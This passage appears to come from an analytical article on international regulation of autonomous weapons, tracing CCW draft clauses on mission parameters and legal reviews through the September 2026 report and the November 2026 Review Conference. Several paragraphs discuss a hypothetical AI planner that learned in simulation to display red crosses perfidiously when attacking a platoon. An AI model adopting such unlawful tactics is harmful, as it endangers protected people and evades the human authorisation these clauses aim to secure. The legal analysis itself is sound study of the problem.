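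Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines may obey the law better than soldiers. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's delegate saying at a preparatory meeting in September that such weapons have major advantages and can significantly reduce harm from the standpoint of humanitarian law. Ronald Arkin argued earlier, and more specifically, that a machine feels no fear or anger, and that an uncrewed vehicle can risk waiting to see whether a surrender is genuine when a frightened soldier might shoot. Engineers can also lock a machine's emblem display more reliably than they can control what a soldier paints on a truck.

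This is a good argument for machines that apply fixed, well-tested methods. It is weaker for systems that invent their own, since nobody has measured how often such systems or human soldiers would commit perfidy. The systems' errors may also be harder to contain. If one soldier feigns surrender, the others in his unit know it is wrong and may refuse to join him, but 200 vehicles with the same planner may all use the tactic on the same day. For the three bans, the evidence supports strict limits on which methods a system may use better than it supports a general claim that machines are more or less lawful than people.

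### From the December draft to the September report

The expert group finished its report in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

The *Rolling text* of December 2025 contained two clauses especially relevant to learning systems. Under the first, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Under the second, states should review later changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The group had agreed on the wording only provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text.

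Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes objections in January to the word "significantly" and to presenting legal reviews as mere recommendations. The first objection is understandable, because a designer may consider a red cross on a display panel a minor change. During the final session, Britain suggested reviewing changes with a "material impact", a standard more familiar to weapons reviewers. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch explains that his revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous.

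Israel sought a more fundamental change to the clause on mission parameters. By then the clause barred a system from modifying its parameters "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel wanted to bar only modifications that would violate the law of armed conflict, on the grounds that lawful updates can be made within preset limits without a person involved in real time. Under Israel's wording, the army would have to judge whether a change was lawful, but no person would have to authorise it. A system that could not recognise perfidy could then make an unlawful change that nobody had examined.

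The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September. A few hours earlier, the clause on mission parameters was still in the text as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye then put on record its understanding that the paragraph allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Legal reviews were in paragraph 37, among the provisions that used the word "must". Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted that word only on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

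In den Bosch later told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report contained a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. Neither his summary nor Türkiye's statement gives the final wording of the two clauses. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In one deletion, on 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. Delegations could not agree whether the paragraph should say "shall" or "should".

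### Whether the clauses reach a tactic learned before deployment

The clause on mission parameters covers a system that changes its own limits in the field. It would miss the planner at the crossroads, which learned in a simulator to use red crosses and so did not need to change its limits in the field. It would also miss a language-model planner that generated the tactic during the mission without further training.

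Another difficulty is that the December draft did not define "mission parameters", though a neighbouring clause listed types of target, duration, area and number of engagements as limits on an operation. The planner attacked its assigned platoon at the right place and within the allotted time. Even if it had learned to use red crosses that morning, it might not have modified any of those limits.

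An army could make the clause cover more by writing permitted methods into the mission parameters. If the lieutenant's parameters allowed the vehicles to display only convoy numbers, a planner that changed that limit on its own would violate the clause. As with runtime monitors, this would work much better for emblems than for bait.

The review clauses better cover tactics learned before deployment. A first review should examine the trained planner, and a later one should examine any retrained version whose methods have materially changed. The December draft also called for realistic simulations, but it did not mention perfidy, hostage-taking or human shields. It named distinction, proportionality and precautions only as examples of the rules that users of autonomous weapons must obey, so the other bans still apply.

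The report might not cover the planner at all. Paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Before adoption, In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" in that paragraph meant one that the attacking personnel had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. He contrasted this with a general category from which the system picks its own targets, which does not take a weapon outside the definition. This seems to imply that a weapon sent against a formation chosen by people may be excluded, and the planner might be excluded for that reason, since the lieutenant chose the platoon and the planner chose only how to fight it.

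Aurel Sari reads the definition more broadly in other respects. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he notes that it now requires components only to operate together, no longer to be "functionally integrated". A sensor or analytical program that might feed information to an autonomous weapon could therefore count as part of one and need an Article 36 review, though he finds it unclear whether states intended this. On this reading, a planning program could be covered when it directs autonomous weapons, but one that only routes supply trucks would still be outside the definition.

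### The Review Conference

The parties to the CCW were next due to decide what to do with the report at their Review Conference in November 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control or accountability.

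The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference ended on 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

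Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because states now have an agreed text to build on, but any of the 128 parties can block a decision, and two more years of talks may not bring the largest military powers closer to accepting binding rules.

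Some observers and former officers told reporters that states should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Both processes produced binding bans, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and come sooner, but it might not bind the armies most likely to deploy systems that learn their own tactics. Those armies would still be bound by the rules on perfidy and emblems that they have accepted or that are customary law, but the uncertainty about tactics that nobody chose would remain.
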